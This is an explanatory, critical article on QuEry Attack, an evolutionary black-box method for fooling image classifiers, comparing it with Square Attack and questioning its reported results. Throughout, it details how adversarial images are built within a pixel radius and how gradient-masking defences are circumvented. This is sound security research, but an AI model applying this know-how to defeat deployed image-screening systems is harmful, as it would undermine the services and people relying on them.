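# QuEry Attack: Raz Lapid's evolutionary black-box attack on image classifiers

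## What problem was QuEry Attack meant to solve?

QuEry Attack is an algorithm for fooling image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture and return a score for each possible label. It repeatedly makes slight changes to a picture until a wrong label gets the highest score. Raz Lapid, Zvika Haramaty and Moshe Sipper, computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, described it in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, posted as a preprint in August 2022 and published in the journal *Algorithms* on 31 October. The name is short for Query-Efficient Evolutionary Attack, and it reflects two complaints about earlier methods for attackers who could not look inside a classifier. The methods needed too many tries to fool the classifier, and most relied on gradients, the slopes that show which way to change each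 pixel. Many defences of the time had made gradients useless.

### Adversarial examples and the radius

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that a model gets wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea to a 1988 work by Kearns and Li, followed in 2004 by studies showing that such inputs could fool spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to find adversarial examples, and this method made the idea famous.

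Lapid and colleagues treat the classifier as a function *f* that turns a picture into one score per label. The picture *x* is a long list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel, and *y* is its correct label. An altered picture x̂ counts as an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_{c} f_c(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{x}\in[0,1]^d$$

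This means that the top-scoring label is no longer *y*, no value has changed by more than ε, and the result is still a valid picture. The double bars with the ∞ sign stand for the largest change to any value in the picture, and ε is the radius. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses the same condition for its random-search attack, which became QuEry Attack's main comparison.

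Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius is easiest to read in those steps. If ε = 6/255 and a pixel's red, green and blue values are 120, 200 and 3, the attacker may set red anywhere from 114 to 126, green from 194 to 206, and blue from 0 to 9, since blue cannot drop below zero. The change in shade is faint, but the limit applies to each value separately, and the attacker may change any number of them. Inception-v3, one of the classifiers that Lapid and colleagues attacked, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can change 268,203 values at once.

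The radius is a rough substitute for human perception. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, point out that the original requirement was a change the human eye cannot perceive. Nobody can build human eyesight into an algorithm, so researchers use a distance instead. This is reasonable at a radius of 6 steps but much less so at 60, which Lapid and colleagues allowed on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. At 60, a value can move by almost a quarter of its whole range. In a competition entry about the attack, Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper called their images "entirely indistinguishable to the human eye", which is hard to believe at that radius.

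### What the attacker has to work with

With white-box access, the attacker has the network's design and its weights and can compute the gradient. For every value in the picture, the gradient gives how much a small nudge would raise or lower the classifier's error. The simplest attack then takes a single step. It moves every value by the full radius in whichever direction increases the error:

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$$

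where ℓ is the error.

With black-box access, the attacker can only submit a picture and read what comes back. Each such exchange is a query. Lapid and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the network's design, settings or training data, and who cannot read any value computed inside it. The attacker does see the logits, the raw scores the network gives every label before turning them into probabilities. NIST calls this a score-based attack, as opposed to a decision-based attack, in which the attacker sees only the winning label.

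Asking for logits instead of probabilities makes little difference, because the logarithm of a probability differs from the logit only by a constant that all labels share. The bigger assumption is that the attacker gets a score for every label. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) noted in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only some of the top labels, and that Google Photos attached labels with no scores. Research has since shifted broadly from score-based attacks to ones that need less feedback, according to Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*.

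Access to a classifier's scores helps an attacker succeed more often and with far fewer queries. Ilyas and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 classifier under several sets of rules, each time trying to force a randomly chosen wrong label at a radius of about 13 steps. With all the scores available, they succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label, they succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

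Queries cost money. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of Clarifai, whose image-screening service charged at least 2.40 dollars per 1,000 queries after a free allowance. At that rate, the median attack would cost about 28 dollars an image if it used the classifier's scores, and about 6,500 dollars if it used only labels. Slow responses and rate limits also make attacks take longer. These prices are from 2018, but in 2025 NIST still named the number of queries as the primary challenge for black-box attacks.

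Ilyas and colleagues set themselves a harder task than Lapid and colleagues did, so the two groups' query counts should not be compared directly. Ilyas and colleagues' attack was targeted, meaning that it succeeded only if the classifier returned a particular wrong label chosen beforehand. QuEry Attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. That can be easy to achieve on ImageNet, a large photo collection with many similar labels. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give the example of a German shepherd classified as a Doberman, and regard untargeted success on ImageNet as the less meaningful measure of an attack. For a defence, however, withstanding untargeted attacks is the stricter test. Lapid and colleagues believed their method would adapt easily to targeted attacks, but they reported success rates only for untargeted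 ones.

### Why avoid gradients?

An attacker without the target model's weights can still use gradients indirectly, for example by training a substitute network, attacking it with white-box methods, and hoping the altered image fools the target too. Researchers call this carry-over effect transferability. Lapid and colleagues object that the substitute often matches the target poorly and takes a lot of resources to train.

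Another way is to estimate the gradient from queries by changing one input value slightly, comparing the scores, and repeating this for each of the other values. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) calculated in *GenAttack* that a single step of this attack on Inception-v3 takes 536,406 queries, two for each of the 268,203 input values. Ilyas and colleagues cut the total number of queries by two to three orders of magnitude by probing in random directions instead of one value at a time.

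Some defences, though, leave the attacker no useful gradient to follow, whether exact or estimated, an effect known as gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every colour value to one of 8 levels, about 36 steps apart, before the classifier receives the image. A tiny change to a value almost always disappears in the rounding, which leaves the scores unchanged and the slope at zero. The classifier itself is no more robust, because changing a value near the midpoint between two levels by 6 steps can move it a whole level, and that can change the scores.

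Other defences mask gradients by adding randomness, or by chaining together so many computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes extremely large. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six completely and one partly. To get past rounding and similar steps, they ran the defence as normal but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. An attacker can only do this if they know what the defence is, and a black-box attacker doesn't.

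A search that doesn't use gradients doesn't need the trick. It makes a change large enough to affect the classifier's scores, submits the image, and keeps the change if the scores move in the attacker's favor. A black-box attack can therefore do better than a white-box one, which Athalye and colleagues treat as a warning sign for defenders. An attacker with full access could also run the black-box attack, so white-box attacks should never do worse. If they do, masked gradients are a likely reason.

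Lapid and colleagues state without qualification that gradient masking does not affect QuEry Attack. This is right insofar as the attack uses no gradients, but randomness can still mislead its search, because a candidate can score well by luck. Their claim that masking also threatens earlier black-box attacks as a group is too broad, because attacks that use a substitute network take the gradient from the attacker's own network, which need not contain the defence.

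Avoiding gradients gives no special advantage against adversarial training, in which developers train the network on correctly labelled adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues concluded that this defence does not mask gradients, so gradient attacks work as they should against it. Under these attacks, the network still classified 47% of pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at a radius of about 8 steps.

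### Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies

QuEry Attack searches with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on natural selection. The algorithm keeps a population of candidates, which in an image attack are differently altered copies of the same picture. It ranks them by a number called fitness. In QuEry Attack, lower fitness is better, the reverse of the usual convention. Because fitness depends on the classifier's scores, evaluating a candidate requires a query.

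The algorithm then picks parents, favouring the fitter candidates (selection), and combines parts of two parents to make each child (crossover). Small random changes to the children (mutation) let the search reach alterations that neither parent had. Many versions also copy the best candidate unchanged into the next round so that it isn't lost (elitism). Each round is called a generation, and the rounds continue until a candidate fools the classifier or the query budget runs out.

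QuEry Attack keeps 70 candidate images, so a full generation can use 70 queries, while Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search keeps one image and uses one query per try. Keeping a population therefore saves queries only if combining good candidates leads to a wrong label in far fewer rounds.

An evolution strategy is a different kind of search, despite the similar name. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, describe it as repeatedly updating a probability distribution that represents the current belief about where the best solutions lie. The algorithm draws samples from the distribution, scores them, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones, without needing to combine parent solutions.

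Roith and colleagues prove that the natural evolution strategy, a popular evolutionary method that Ilyas and colleagues used, follows an approximate gradient when the function is smooth and there are many samples. If it samples only tiny changes, it can therefore run into the same flat surface that defeats other gradient attacks. Alzantot and colleagues argued that attacks that estimate gradients cannot be applied directly to defences with steps like rounding.

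QuEry Attack is a genetic algorithm, although it is sometimes called an evolution strategy. Lapid and his coauthors had to state the type of evolutionary computation in their competition entry. The suggested answers included evolution strategies, but the team wrote "GA (genetic algorithms)". The algorithm fits that label because it has parents, crossover and an elite candidate, and it has no distribution that it updates from round to round.

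### Earlier evolutionary attacks

The earlier attack most similar to QuEry Attack is Alzantot and colleagues' GenAttack, a genetic algorithm that starts from random noise within the radius and evolves it towards a label the attacker chooses. On Inception-v3, GenAttack needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO, an older attack that estimates gradients one value at a time. Lapid and colleagues did not test against GenAttack because, they said, a targeted attack is not directly comparable with theirs.

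In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) limited the change differently, altering only one pixel but by any amount. They used differential evolution, which makes each new candidate by combining existing ones and keeps it only if it beats the parent it would replace. Each of their 400 candidates consisted of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The attack fooled AlexNet, an older network, on 16% of ImageNet test images. It could take thousands of queries, and changing a pixel from black to white goes far outside any radius that QuEry Attack uses.

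Meunier and colleagues' tiling attack adds the same change to every pixel within a small square tile, so its evolution strategies choose one number per tile and colour instead of one per pixel and colour. They also found that random tiled noise can fool ImageNet classifiers in a single attempt, and that starting the search from such noise sharply cuts the number of queries. Much of any evolutionary attack's success may therefore come from a good starting pattern rather than from evolution.

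Their attack also works under the conditions closest to QuEry Attack's. It uses the model's logits, keeps its changes to the image within a set radius, and has an untargeted version. Lapid and colleagues do not mention it in their review of earlier work or compare QuEry Attack with it in their tests.

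## How does the algorithm find an adversarial image?

QuEry Attack takes its starting images, its way of changing them and most of its scoring rule from Square Attack, the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues. QuEry Attack's main addition is a population of candidate images. Square Attack is simpler, so this section describes it first.

### Square Attack's single candidate

Square Attack works on one altered copy of the picture. It first divides the picture into vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe it shifts red, green and blue up or down by the full radius, choosing the direction for each colour at random. At a radius of 6 steps, for example, one stripe might have 6 more red, 6 less green and 6 more blue.

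The attack then picks a square region at random. For each colour it adds either 2ε or −2ε to every value in the square, and clips any value that has left the radius or the valid range. It submits the result and computes a loss, which is the score of the correct label minus the best score among the other labels:

$$L = f_y(\hat{x}) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(\hat{x})$$

If the loss has fallen, the new picture replaces the old one. Otherwise the attack discards the new picture and tries another square. When the loss is below zero, a wrong label has the top score and the attack stops.

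Adding twice the radius, 2ε, works even though no value may move by more than ε, because nearly every value already sits at one end of its allowed range. Adding 2ε takes a value from the bottom of the range to the top, and clipping brings back any value that was already at the top. All values of the same colour (red, green or blue) in the square therefore finish at the same end. Square Attack searches almost entirely among images in which every value has moved as far as allowed, because Andriushchenko and colleagues had observed that successful attacks usually have this property.

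### One generation of QuEry Attack

Lapid and colleagues replace the single candidate with 70. With the settings they used in all their experiments, their pseudocode comes to this:

1. Make 70 copies of the original picture, each with its own random stripes.
2. Submit the copies. If the classifier mislabels any of them, stop.
3. Otherwise, compute each copy's fitness from its scores, and carry the fittest one (the elite) unchanged into the next generation.
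4. Hold a tournament to choose a parent: draw 25 of the 70 candidates at random and take the fittest. Choose the other parent the same way.
5. Cross the parents to make two children.
6. Mutate a copy of each child by adding a random square, as in Square Attack. Put both mutated copies and one unmutated child into the next generation.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for 23 pairs of parents, then go back to step 2.

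Each pair of parents produces three pictures, so 23 pairs produce 69, and the elite picture brings the total back to 70. If it hasn't found an adversarial image, the search stops after 600 generations (42,000 queries) on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and after 1,200 generations (84,000 queries) on ImageNet.

Tournaments this large strongly favour the best candidates. If the 25 candidates in a tournament are all different, the fittest candidate wins 36% of tournaments, the top five together win 90%, and the bottom 24 can never win. The pseudocode allows one candidate to win both tournaments, which happens for about one pair in five. Crossing a picture with itself changes nothing, so the unmutated child is a copy of its parent and the query used to evaluate it is wasted. GenAttack, the earlier genetic algorithm, instead selected candidates with probability proportional to their fitness. Lapid and colleagues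 say this selection method has become less common because of known problems.

To cross two parents, the algorithm unrolls each picture into a line of pixels, picks two points at random and swaps the pixels between those points. For example, if it unrolls a 32 by 32 picture row by row and cuts after pixels 320 and 640, the parents exchange rows 11 to 20. One child then has the first parent's pattern at the top and bottom and the second parent's pattern in the middle, so two helpful squares from different parents can end up in the same picture. Lapid and colleagues also tried crossover with a single cut and found that two cuts worked better.

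QuEry Attack lets harmful squares into the population and relies on the next tournaments to remove them, whereas Square Attack rejects a harmful square as soon as it computes the loss. QuEry Attack also discards every parent except the elite, but in the general evolutionary loop that Dong and colleagues describe, parents and children compete for places in the next generation.

QuEry Attack's use of a population makes its search broader but much shallower than Square Attack's. With 42,000 queries, Square Attack can try nearly 42,000 squares one after another, each on top of the best image so far. With the same number of queries, a line of descent in QuEry Attack gains at most about 600 new squares, one per generation, although crossover can bring in squares from other lines. In return, an attacker can submit a whole generation at once instead of waiting for each reply, which Lapid and colleagues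 consider a major advantage. This saves time but doesn't reduce the number of queries.

### What the fitness formula measures

The fitness of a candidate, where lower is better, is

$$\text{fitness}(\hat{x}) = L + \lambda\,\|\hat{x}-x\|_2$$

Here *L* is Square Attack's loss, the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the wrong labels. The last term is a penalty on the straight-line distance from the original picture, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. The weight λ is 1 in all the experiments.

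Suppose the classifier gives the correct label of a 32 by 32 colour picture a score of 9 and the best wrong label a score of 7, and every value has moved by 6/255. The picture has 3,072 values, so the fitness is

$$(9-7) + \frac{6}{255}\sqrt{3072} = 2 + 1.30 = 3.30$$

On a 224 by 224 picture, which has 150,528 values, the penalty alone is about 9.1. A candidate that has fooled the classifier by a margin of 1 would still have a fitness of about 8.1. The algorithm therefore uses the predicted label to determine when to stop, rather than checking whether the fitness has dropped below zero.

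Lapid and colleagues call their objective function novel. Since *L* comes from Square Attack, the novelty has to lie in the distance term. But they cite earlier work on evolutionary attacks by Prochazka and Neruda that also considered distance, treating a low score and a small distance as two separate goals.

They added the penalty because most of their evolved adversarial examples lay at the edge of the allowed region, and they wanted to favour pictures closer to the original. The penalty probably can't do this. If stripes cover the whole picture, every value in the perturbation starts at +ε or −ε. Square mutations keep it at one of these two values, and crossover only swaps existing values. Every candidate in every generation is therefore the same distance from the original, ε times the square root of the number of values. The penalty adds the same 1.30 to all 70 fitness values, which doesn't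 change their order, so every tournament would have the same winner with λ set to zero.

Lapid and colleagues gave further evidence of this when a reviewer asked for measures other than accuracy. They replied that "the MSE is always the given epsilon". Strictly, the mean squared error would be ε², but the reply only makes sense if every pixel value moves by the full radius. All the candidate images would then be equally far from the original, so the penalty on distance could not favour closer ones.

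The exception is pixels that are already close to black or white, assuming that the code keeps values in the valid range, as the definition of an adversarial example requires. A black pixel can't get darker, so trying to darken it adds nothing to the penalty. If 5% of the values in a 224 by 224 photograph are zero, a candidate that tries to darken them all has a penalty of 8.9, against 9.1 for one that brightens them all. This difference could decide a close tournament. The effect should be larger on MNIST, where most of each picture is black background. On a black 28 by 28 picture at a radius of 60, the penalty is 6.6 for brightening every pixel and 4.7 for brightening half of them. Lapid and colleagues report no runs without the penalty, so its practical effect is unknown.

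### How large the squares are

The size of a mutation depends on *p*, the share of the picture's pixels that the square should cover. For a picture of height *h* and width *w*, the side of the square is √(*p*·*h*·*w*), rounded to a whole number. Lapid and colleagues start with *p* = 0.1 and halve it eight times as the number of queries grows, so the search makes coarse changes first and finer ones later.

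| Queries used | *p* | Side on a 32 × 32 picture | Side on a 224 × 224 picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 40 | 0.1 | 10 | 71 |
| 40–200 | 0.05 | 7 | 50 |
| 200–800 | 0.025 | 5 | 35 |
| 800–4,000 | 0.0125 | 4 | 25 |
| 4,000–8,000 | 0.0063 | 3 | 18 |
| 8,000–16,000 | 0.0031 | 2 | 13 |
| 16,000–24,000 | 0.0016 | 1 | 9 |
| 24,000–32,000 | 0.0008 | 1 | 6 |
| over 32,000 | 0.0004 | 1 | 4 |

QuEry Attack takes its halving points from Square Attack and multiplies them by four. Andriushchenko and colleagues set the original points for a budget of 10,000 queries and rescaled them for other budgets, so a factor of four suits QuEry Attack's budget of 42,000 queries on small images. The ImageNet budget is twice as large, but Lapid and colleagues give only one schedule. An ImageNet search that used its whole budget would therefore spend more than 60% of its queries on the smallest squares.

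The schedule also fits awkwardly with a population. QuEry Attack draws its first square only after scoring the 70 striped pictures, and by then the query count has passed 40. If the halving follows the number of queries, as the paper describes, the algorithm never uses *p* = 0.1. Its largest squares then have sides of 7 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on a 224 by 224 picture, and these last only two generations before the next halving.

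This probably does little harm. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the same effective starting value, 0.05, for ImageNet and found that the choice hardly mattered. On the ResNet-50 image classifier, Square Attack averaged fewer than 140 queries for every starting value they tried between 0.0125 and 0.4.

### Why stripes and squares fool these networks

Lapid and colleagues attacked classifiers that are convolutional networks. The first layer of such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the results. An attacker limited to changing a certain number of pixels will usually disturb this sum most by changing all the pixels under a filter together.

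Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a square has room for a convolutional filter in the most positions. With 100 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 10 by 10 square has room for 64 positions, a 5 by 20 rectangle for 54, and a 2 by 50 strip for none. Because the proof only counts positions, it gives an intuition about the first layer but doesn't guarantee any effect on the classifier's final label.

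They make a similar argument for moving all the values of one colour in the same direction. Neighbouring pixels often affect the loss in the same way. If all 100 pixels in a 10 by 10 square affect it equally, shifting them all in one direction has 100 times the effect of shifting one. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the total effect is typically only about 10 times that of a single shift.

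For the stripes the case is mainly experimental. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran versions of Square Attack with different parts swapped out against ResNet-50, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures at a radius of about 13 steps. Every version eventually fooled the network on all of them, so the versions differ only in the number of queries:

| Shape of each change | Direction of the change | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
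|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Same within each colour | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |
| Square | Same within each colour | Uniform random | 91 | 26 |
| Rectangle | Same within each colour | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Random for each value | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Scattered pixels | Same within each colour | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Scattered pixels | Random for each value | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
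| Scattered pixels | Random for each value | Uniform random | 393 | 132 |

Starting with stripes instead of random noise cuts the median number of queries by more than half, from 26 to 11, but the average by only a fifth. The stripes seem to help most with pictures that were already easy to attack. Replacing the squares with scattered pixels raises the average more than fourfold, so the squares matter more for pictures that are hard to attack. The stripes don't have to be vertical, as horizontal ones gave an average of 83 queries.

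QuEry Attack benefits more from the stripes than Square Attack does, because it starts with 70 striped versions of the picture and Square Attack starts with one. If random stripes fooled the classifier on a given picture only 3% of the time, 70 draws would still have an 88% chance of including a success before any selection, crossover or mutation.

### What the description leaves open

In the paper's text, the algorithm adds stripes along the image, as Square Attack does, but in the pseudocode it adds only one stripe, one pixel wide, for each colour. On a 224 by 224 image, that would change 672 of the 150,528 values, or less than 0.5%.

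The pseudocode is probably wrong here. Lapid and colleagues report a median of one query in several of their ImageNet tests, so the first striped picture fooled the classifier at least half the time. Three thin lines are very unlikely to do that, but stripes across the whole picture can. For example, Square Attack also had a median of one query on VGG-16-BN, another classifier in those tests, at a radius of about 13 steps.

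The difference affects the distance penalty. With one stripe per colour, nearly all values would start out unchanged, and the penalty at a radius of 6 would be only about 0.6. Adding a 50 by 50 square would raise it to about 2.1. The penalty would then noticeably affect how candidate images rank, and would count against the large changes that the attack depends on.

A smaller disagreement is that the text rounds the side of the square to the nearest whole number, while the pseudocode rounds it up. At *p* = 0.1, the side is 10 or 11 pixels on CIFAR-10, and 71 either way on a 224 by 224 picture. The pseudocode also defines *h* as the height of the picture, then reuses Square Attack's lines for placing the square, where *h* is the side of the square. Read literally, the pseudocode would make every mutation cover the whole picture, which is surely a mistake.

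The same mismatches appear in *Attackar* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022), an early version of the paper that used another name for the algorithm. *Attackar* gives the smallest radius as 0.025, or 6.4 steps, while the journal version gives 6, but the success rates and query counts are identical. The journal article links to the team's code on GitHub, but the article itself does not make clear which stripes, rounding and exact radius produced the published results.

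It is also unclear how the team counted queries. The paper sets the maximum at the number of generations times the population size, which counts the elite again in every generation although its scores are already known. A median of one query means that the count stops at the first success, not at the end of the generation. This is fair for an attacker who submits images one at a time, but one who sends all 70 together, to get the speed that Lapid and colleagues advertise, uses 70 queries even if the first image works.

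*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (Duwe, 2026) describes a later evolution strategy that saves queries by submitting only some of its candidates to the classifier, which allows 80% more generations for the same number of queries. That attack uses only the winning label, so its savings may not carry over directly to an attack that uses scores.

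## How well does it work, and how much does evolution add?

Lapid and colleagues tested QuEry Attack on three widely used convolutional networks, Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN, using images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For MNIST, they trained their own small network. Each test used 200 randomly picked images that the network classified correctly.

Lapid and his colleagues compared QuEry Attack with Square Attack and AdversarialPSO, giving all three the same limits of 84,000 queries per image on ImageNet and 42,000 on the other datasets. AdversarialPSO, by Mosli and colleagues, uses particle swarm optimisation. In this method, a group of candidates moves through the space of possible pictures, and each is drawn towards both the best position it has found and the best the group has found.

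The table shows QuEry Attack and Square Attack at three radii. Each cell gives the success rate, then the median number of queries.

| Network | QuEry, ε = 24 | Square, ε = 24 | QuEry, ε = 12 | Square, ε = 12 | QuEry, ε = 6 | Square, ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 100%, 1 | 100%, 5 | 100%, 22 | 95.5%, 32 | 99.5%, 276 | 99.0%, 263 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100%, 1 | 99.5%, 5 | 100%, 13 | 100%, 26 | 100%, 211 | 99.0%, 248 |
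| ImageNet, VGG-16-BN | 100%, 1 | 100%, 5 | 100%, 1 | 100%, 5 | 100%, 77 | 100%, 86 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 100%, 1 | 89.5%, 5 | 97.5%, 20 | 94.5%, 77 | 91.0%, 428 | 95.5%, 776 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 100%, 2 | 92.0%, 8 | 100%, 96 | 87.0%, 110 | 99.0%, 565 | 87.0%, 449 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16-BN | 100%, 1 | 89.5%, 5 | 98.0%, 60 | 87.0%, 86 | 95.5%, 741 | 88.5%, 890 |

On MNIST at a radius of 60, QuEry Attack and Square Attack performed almost equally well. QuEry Attack had a success rate of 93.5% with 72 queries, and Square Attack had 93.0% with 77.

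### Where the stripes do the work

QuEry Attack uses its first 70 queries on randomly striped copies of the image. If the median query count is 70 or less, the stripes fooled the network on at least half of the images before any selection, crossover or mutation.

Counting the tests at a radius of 18 and the two on MNIST, 18 of QuEry Attack's 26 median query counts are 70 or less. At a radius of 24, every median is 1 or 2, and even at 12, five of the six are 70 or less. Lapid and colleagues acknowledge that successful attacks are "sometimes found during initialization" and call the stripes highly potent, but "sometimes" understates how often this happens.

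Evolution matters more at a radius of 6, where all six medians are above 70 queries. The typical search is still short, though the budget allowed for hundreds of rounds of breeding. A median of 77 means one round after the stripes, 276 means three, and 741, the highest of all the medians, means ten. Half the pictures took longer than the median, and some must have taken far longer, but Lapid and colleagues give no averages or measures of spread. An average can be several times the median, as it was for Square Attack on ResNet-50.

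The published results lack an obvious baseline, in which an attacker keeps drawing new striped pictures until one works, without any evolution. At a radius of 24, this would do about as well as QuEry Attack on the typical picture, because the two attacks would be the same. At a radius of 6, it would probably do worse, but the results don't show by how much.

### Is it better than Square Attack?

In the competition entry, Lapid and colleagues described past achievements as "either gradient-based (white-box) or of far lesser quality". By that description, Square Attack would be of far lesser quality, since it uses no gradients.

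The table doesn't show that at a radius of 6. On ImageNet, QuEry Attack needed slightly more queries than Square Attack on one network and slightly fewer on the other two, and the success rates differed by at most two pictures out of 200. Results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. QuEry Attack did better on both measures on VGG-16-BN. On Inception-v3 it used far fewer queries but failed twice as often, and on ResNet-50 it succeeded more often but used more queries.

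QuEry Attack looks better than Square Attack at larger radii, but only against Lapid and colleagues' own run of Square Attack. At 12 steps, QuEry Attack's median query counts on ImageNet are 22 for Inception-v3, 13 for ResNet-50 and 1 for VGG-16-BN, compared with 32, 26 and 5 for Square Attack in that run. Andriushchenko and colleagues had published medians of 24, 11 and 1 for Square Attack at a radius of 0.05, or 12.75 steps. These are nearly the same as QuEry Attack's, though the images and exact radius differ.

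QuEry Attack's three medians all fall within the first 70 queries, so they measure only the random stripes. For the easier half of the pictures, repeatedly drawing new stripes took about as many queries as improving one striped picture with squares.

There are good reasons to distrust the rerun. Any altered picture allowed at a radius of 6 is also allowed at 24, so a working attack with a large query budget shouldn't succeed less often as the radius grows. But on CIFAR-10 with Inception-v3, Square Attack's success rate fell from 95.5% at a radius of 6 to 94.5% at 12, 92.5% at 18 and 89.5% at 24. On MNIST it fell from 93% at 60 to 86% at 80. It's also strange that the attack could fool a network within 5 queries on half of the pictures, yet fail on a tenth of the pictures with a budget of 42,000.

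The query counts look wrong too. Square Attack's median is never below 5 in the rerun, although its first striped picture should count as one query, as it does in Torchattacks, another software library that includes the attack. All 26 of its medians (5, 8, 14, 17, 23, 26, 32 and so on up to 890) leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. They include 15 different values, and the odds of 15 arbitrary numbers sharing a remainder are about one in five million. QuEry Attack's medians have no such pattern.

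The likeliest explanation is that the software called the network five times before the first square and three times for each square after that. It might, for instance, have checked the current picture's label, scored that picture again, and then scored the new one. Square Attack needs only one query per square, because an attacker can remember the current score. If this is right, the rerun overstated Square Attack's cost roughly threefold. Recounting with one query for the stripes and one for each square gives these medians at a radius of 6:

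| Network | QuEry Attack | Square Attack, as published in the rerun | Square Attack, recounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 276 | 263 | 87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 211 | 248 | 82 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16-BN | 77 | 86 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 428 | 776 | 258 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 565 | 449 | 149 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16-BN | 741 | 890 | 296 |

On this count, QuEry Attack needs 1.7 to 3.8 times as many queries as Square Attack. This is an inference from the pattern in the numbers, and Lapid and colleagues don't mention any such problem. The recount also doesn't fully match the earlier results. At a radius of 12 on ImageNet, it gives Square Attack medians of 10, 8 and 1. The last two are close to the 11 and 1 that Andriushchenko and colleagues published, but 10 is well below their 24 for Inception-v3.

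The settings of the rerun are also unknown. Lapid and colleagues used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library of attacks and defences, but list only the settings they chose for QuEry Attack. The library's current documentation lists a default limit of 100 steps for Square Attack. They must have raised that limit, because a search that stops after 100 squares could not produce medians of 776 or 890 queries, even at three queries per square.

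"QuEry Attack" may have run Square Attack with the default starting size of 0.8, so that the first squares covered 80% of the picture. Torchattacks has the same default, but it is twice the largest value that Andriushchenko and colleagues tried on ImageNet. On a 224 by 224 picture, the first square would be 200 pixels wide, compared with 50 for the setting they chose. With a budget of tens of thousands of queries, the squares would also stay large for hundreds of steps, because their area is halved later when the budget is larger.

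Lapid and colleagues reported losing days, then weeks, to buggy software and broken links when using other people's code, and they called for common baselines in the field. But their evidence doesn't support the claim that QuEry Attack is more query-efficient than Square Attack. The two are equally efficient in the published figures, and Square Attack is more efficient in the recounted ones.

### The other rivals

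The comparison with AdversarialPSO is even weaker. Because of technical difficulties, Lapid and colleagues ran it only on the networks its code was written for, which were Inception-v3 for ImageNet and networks its developers had trained for CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They then copied the results into the rows for the other networks. AdversarialPSO is therefore listed with a success rate of 95% and a median of 285 queries at a radius of 6 on all three ImageNet networks, although it attacked only one of them.

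On Inception-v3, QuEry Attack succeeded more often (99.5%) with about the same number of queries (276). At larger radii it needed far fewer queries, with a median of 1 against 51 at a radius of 24, but at those radii the stripes alone are usually enough. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 6, AdversarialPSO's median of 223 is lower than any of QuEry Attack's, but it attacked a different network, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

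Comparison with Meunier and colleagues' tiling attack would have been a better test of what evolution adds, because that attack uses evolution strategies under nearly the same rules and on the same three ImageNet architectures. Andriushchenko and colleagues list its median query counts as 20, 20 and 2 at a radius of 0.05. The medians for a genetic algorithm, a random search and an evolution strategy are therefore within a few queries of each other. All three can begin with large blocks or stripes of uniform colour, which already fool these networks much of the time.

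The published numbers don't allow a fair comparison of the attacks on harder pictures, which might reveal a difference between them. Meunier and colleagues fooled Inception-v3 on 99.2% of pictures within 10,000 queries, using 630 on average. QuEry Attack had near-perfect success rates on ImageNet, but it was allowed more than eight times as many queries, and its average query counts weren't reported.

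### What crossover and the population contribute

Lapid and colleagues don't report how the attack performs without crossover or without the population, so the paper doesn't show whether either one helps. Testing this would take ablations, which rerun the attack with one part removed. One ablation would drop crossover and keep only the squares. Another would score 70 striped pictures and start Square Attack from the best one. They also give no figures to support their choice of two cuts over one in crossover. They chose their settings by limited trial and error, so a better-tuned population might do better than the one they tested.

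Population-based search can beat random search on related problems. Williams (2023), in *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation*, generated new candidates from two distributions that imitate crossover and mutation. The attack had a higher success rate than Sparse-RS, a random-search method, and changed fewer pixels. But that attack has two goals, fooling the network and changing as few pixels as possible. A population suits this well because it can hold candidates that balance the two goals differently. QuEry Attack changes nearly every pixel value by the full radius, so there is little to trade off.

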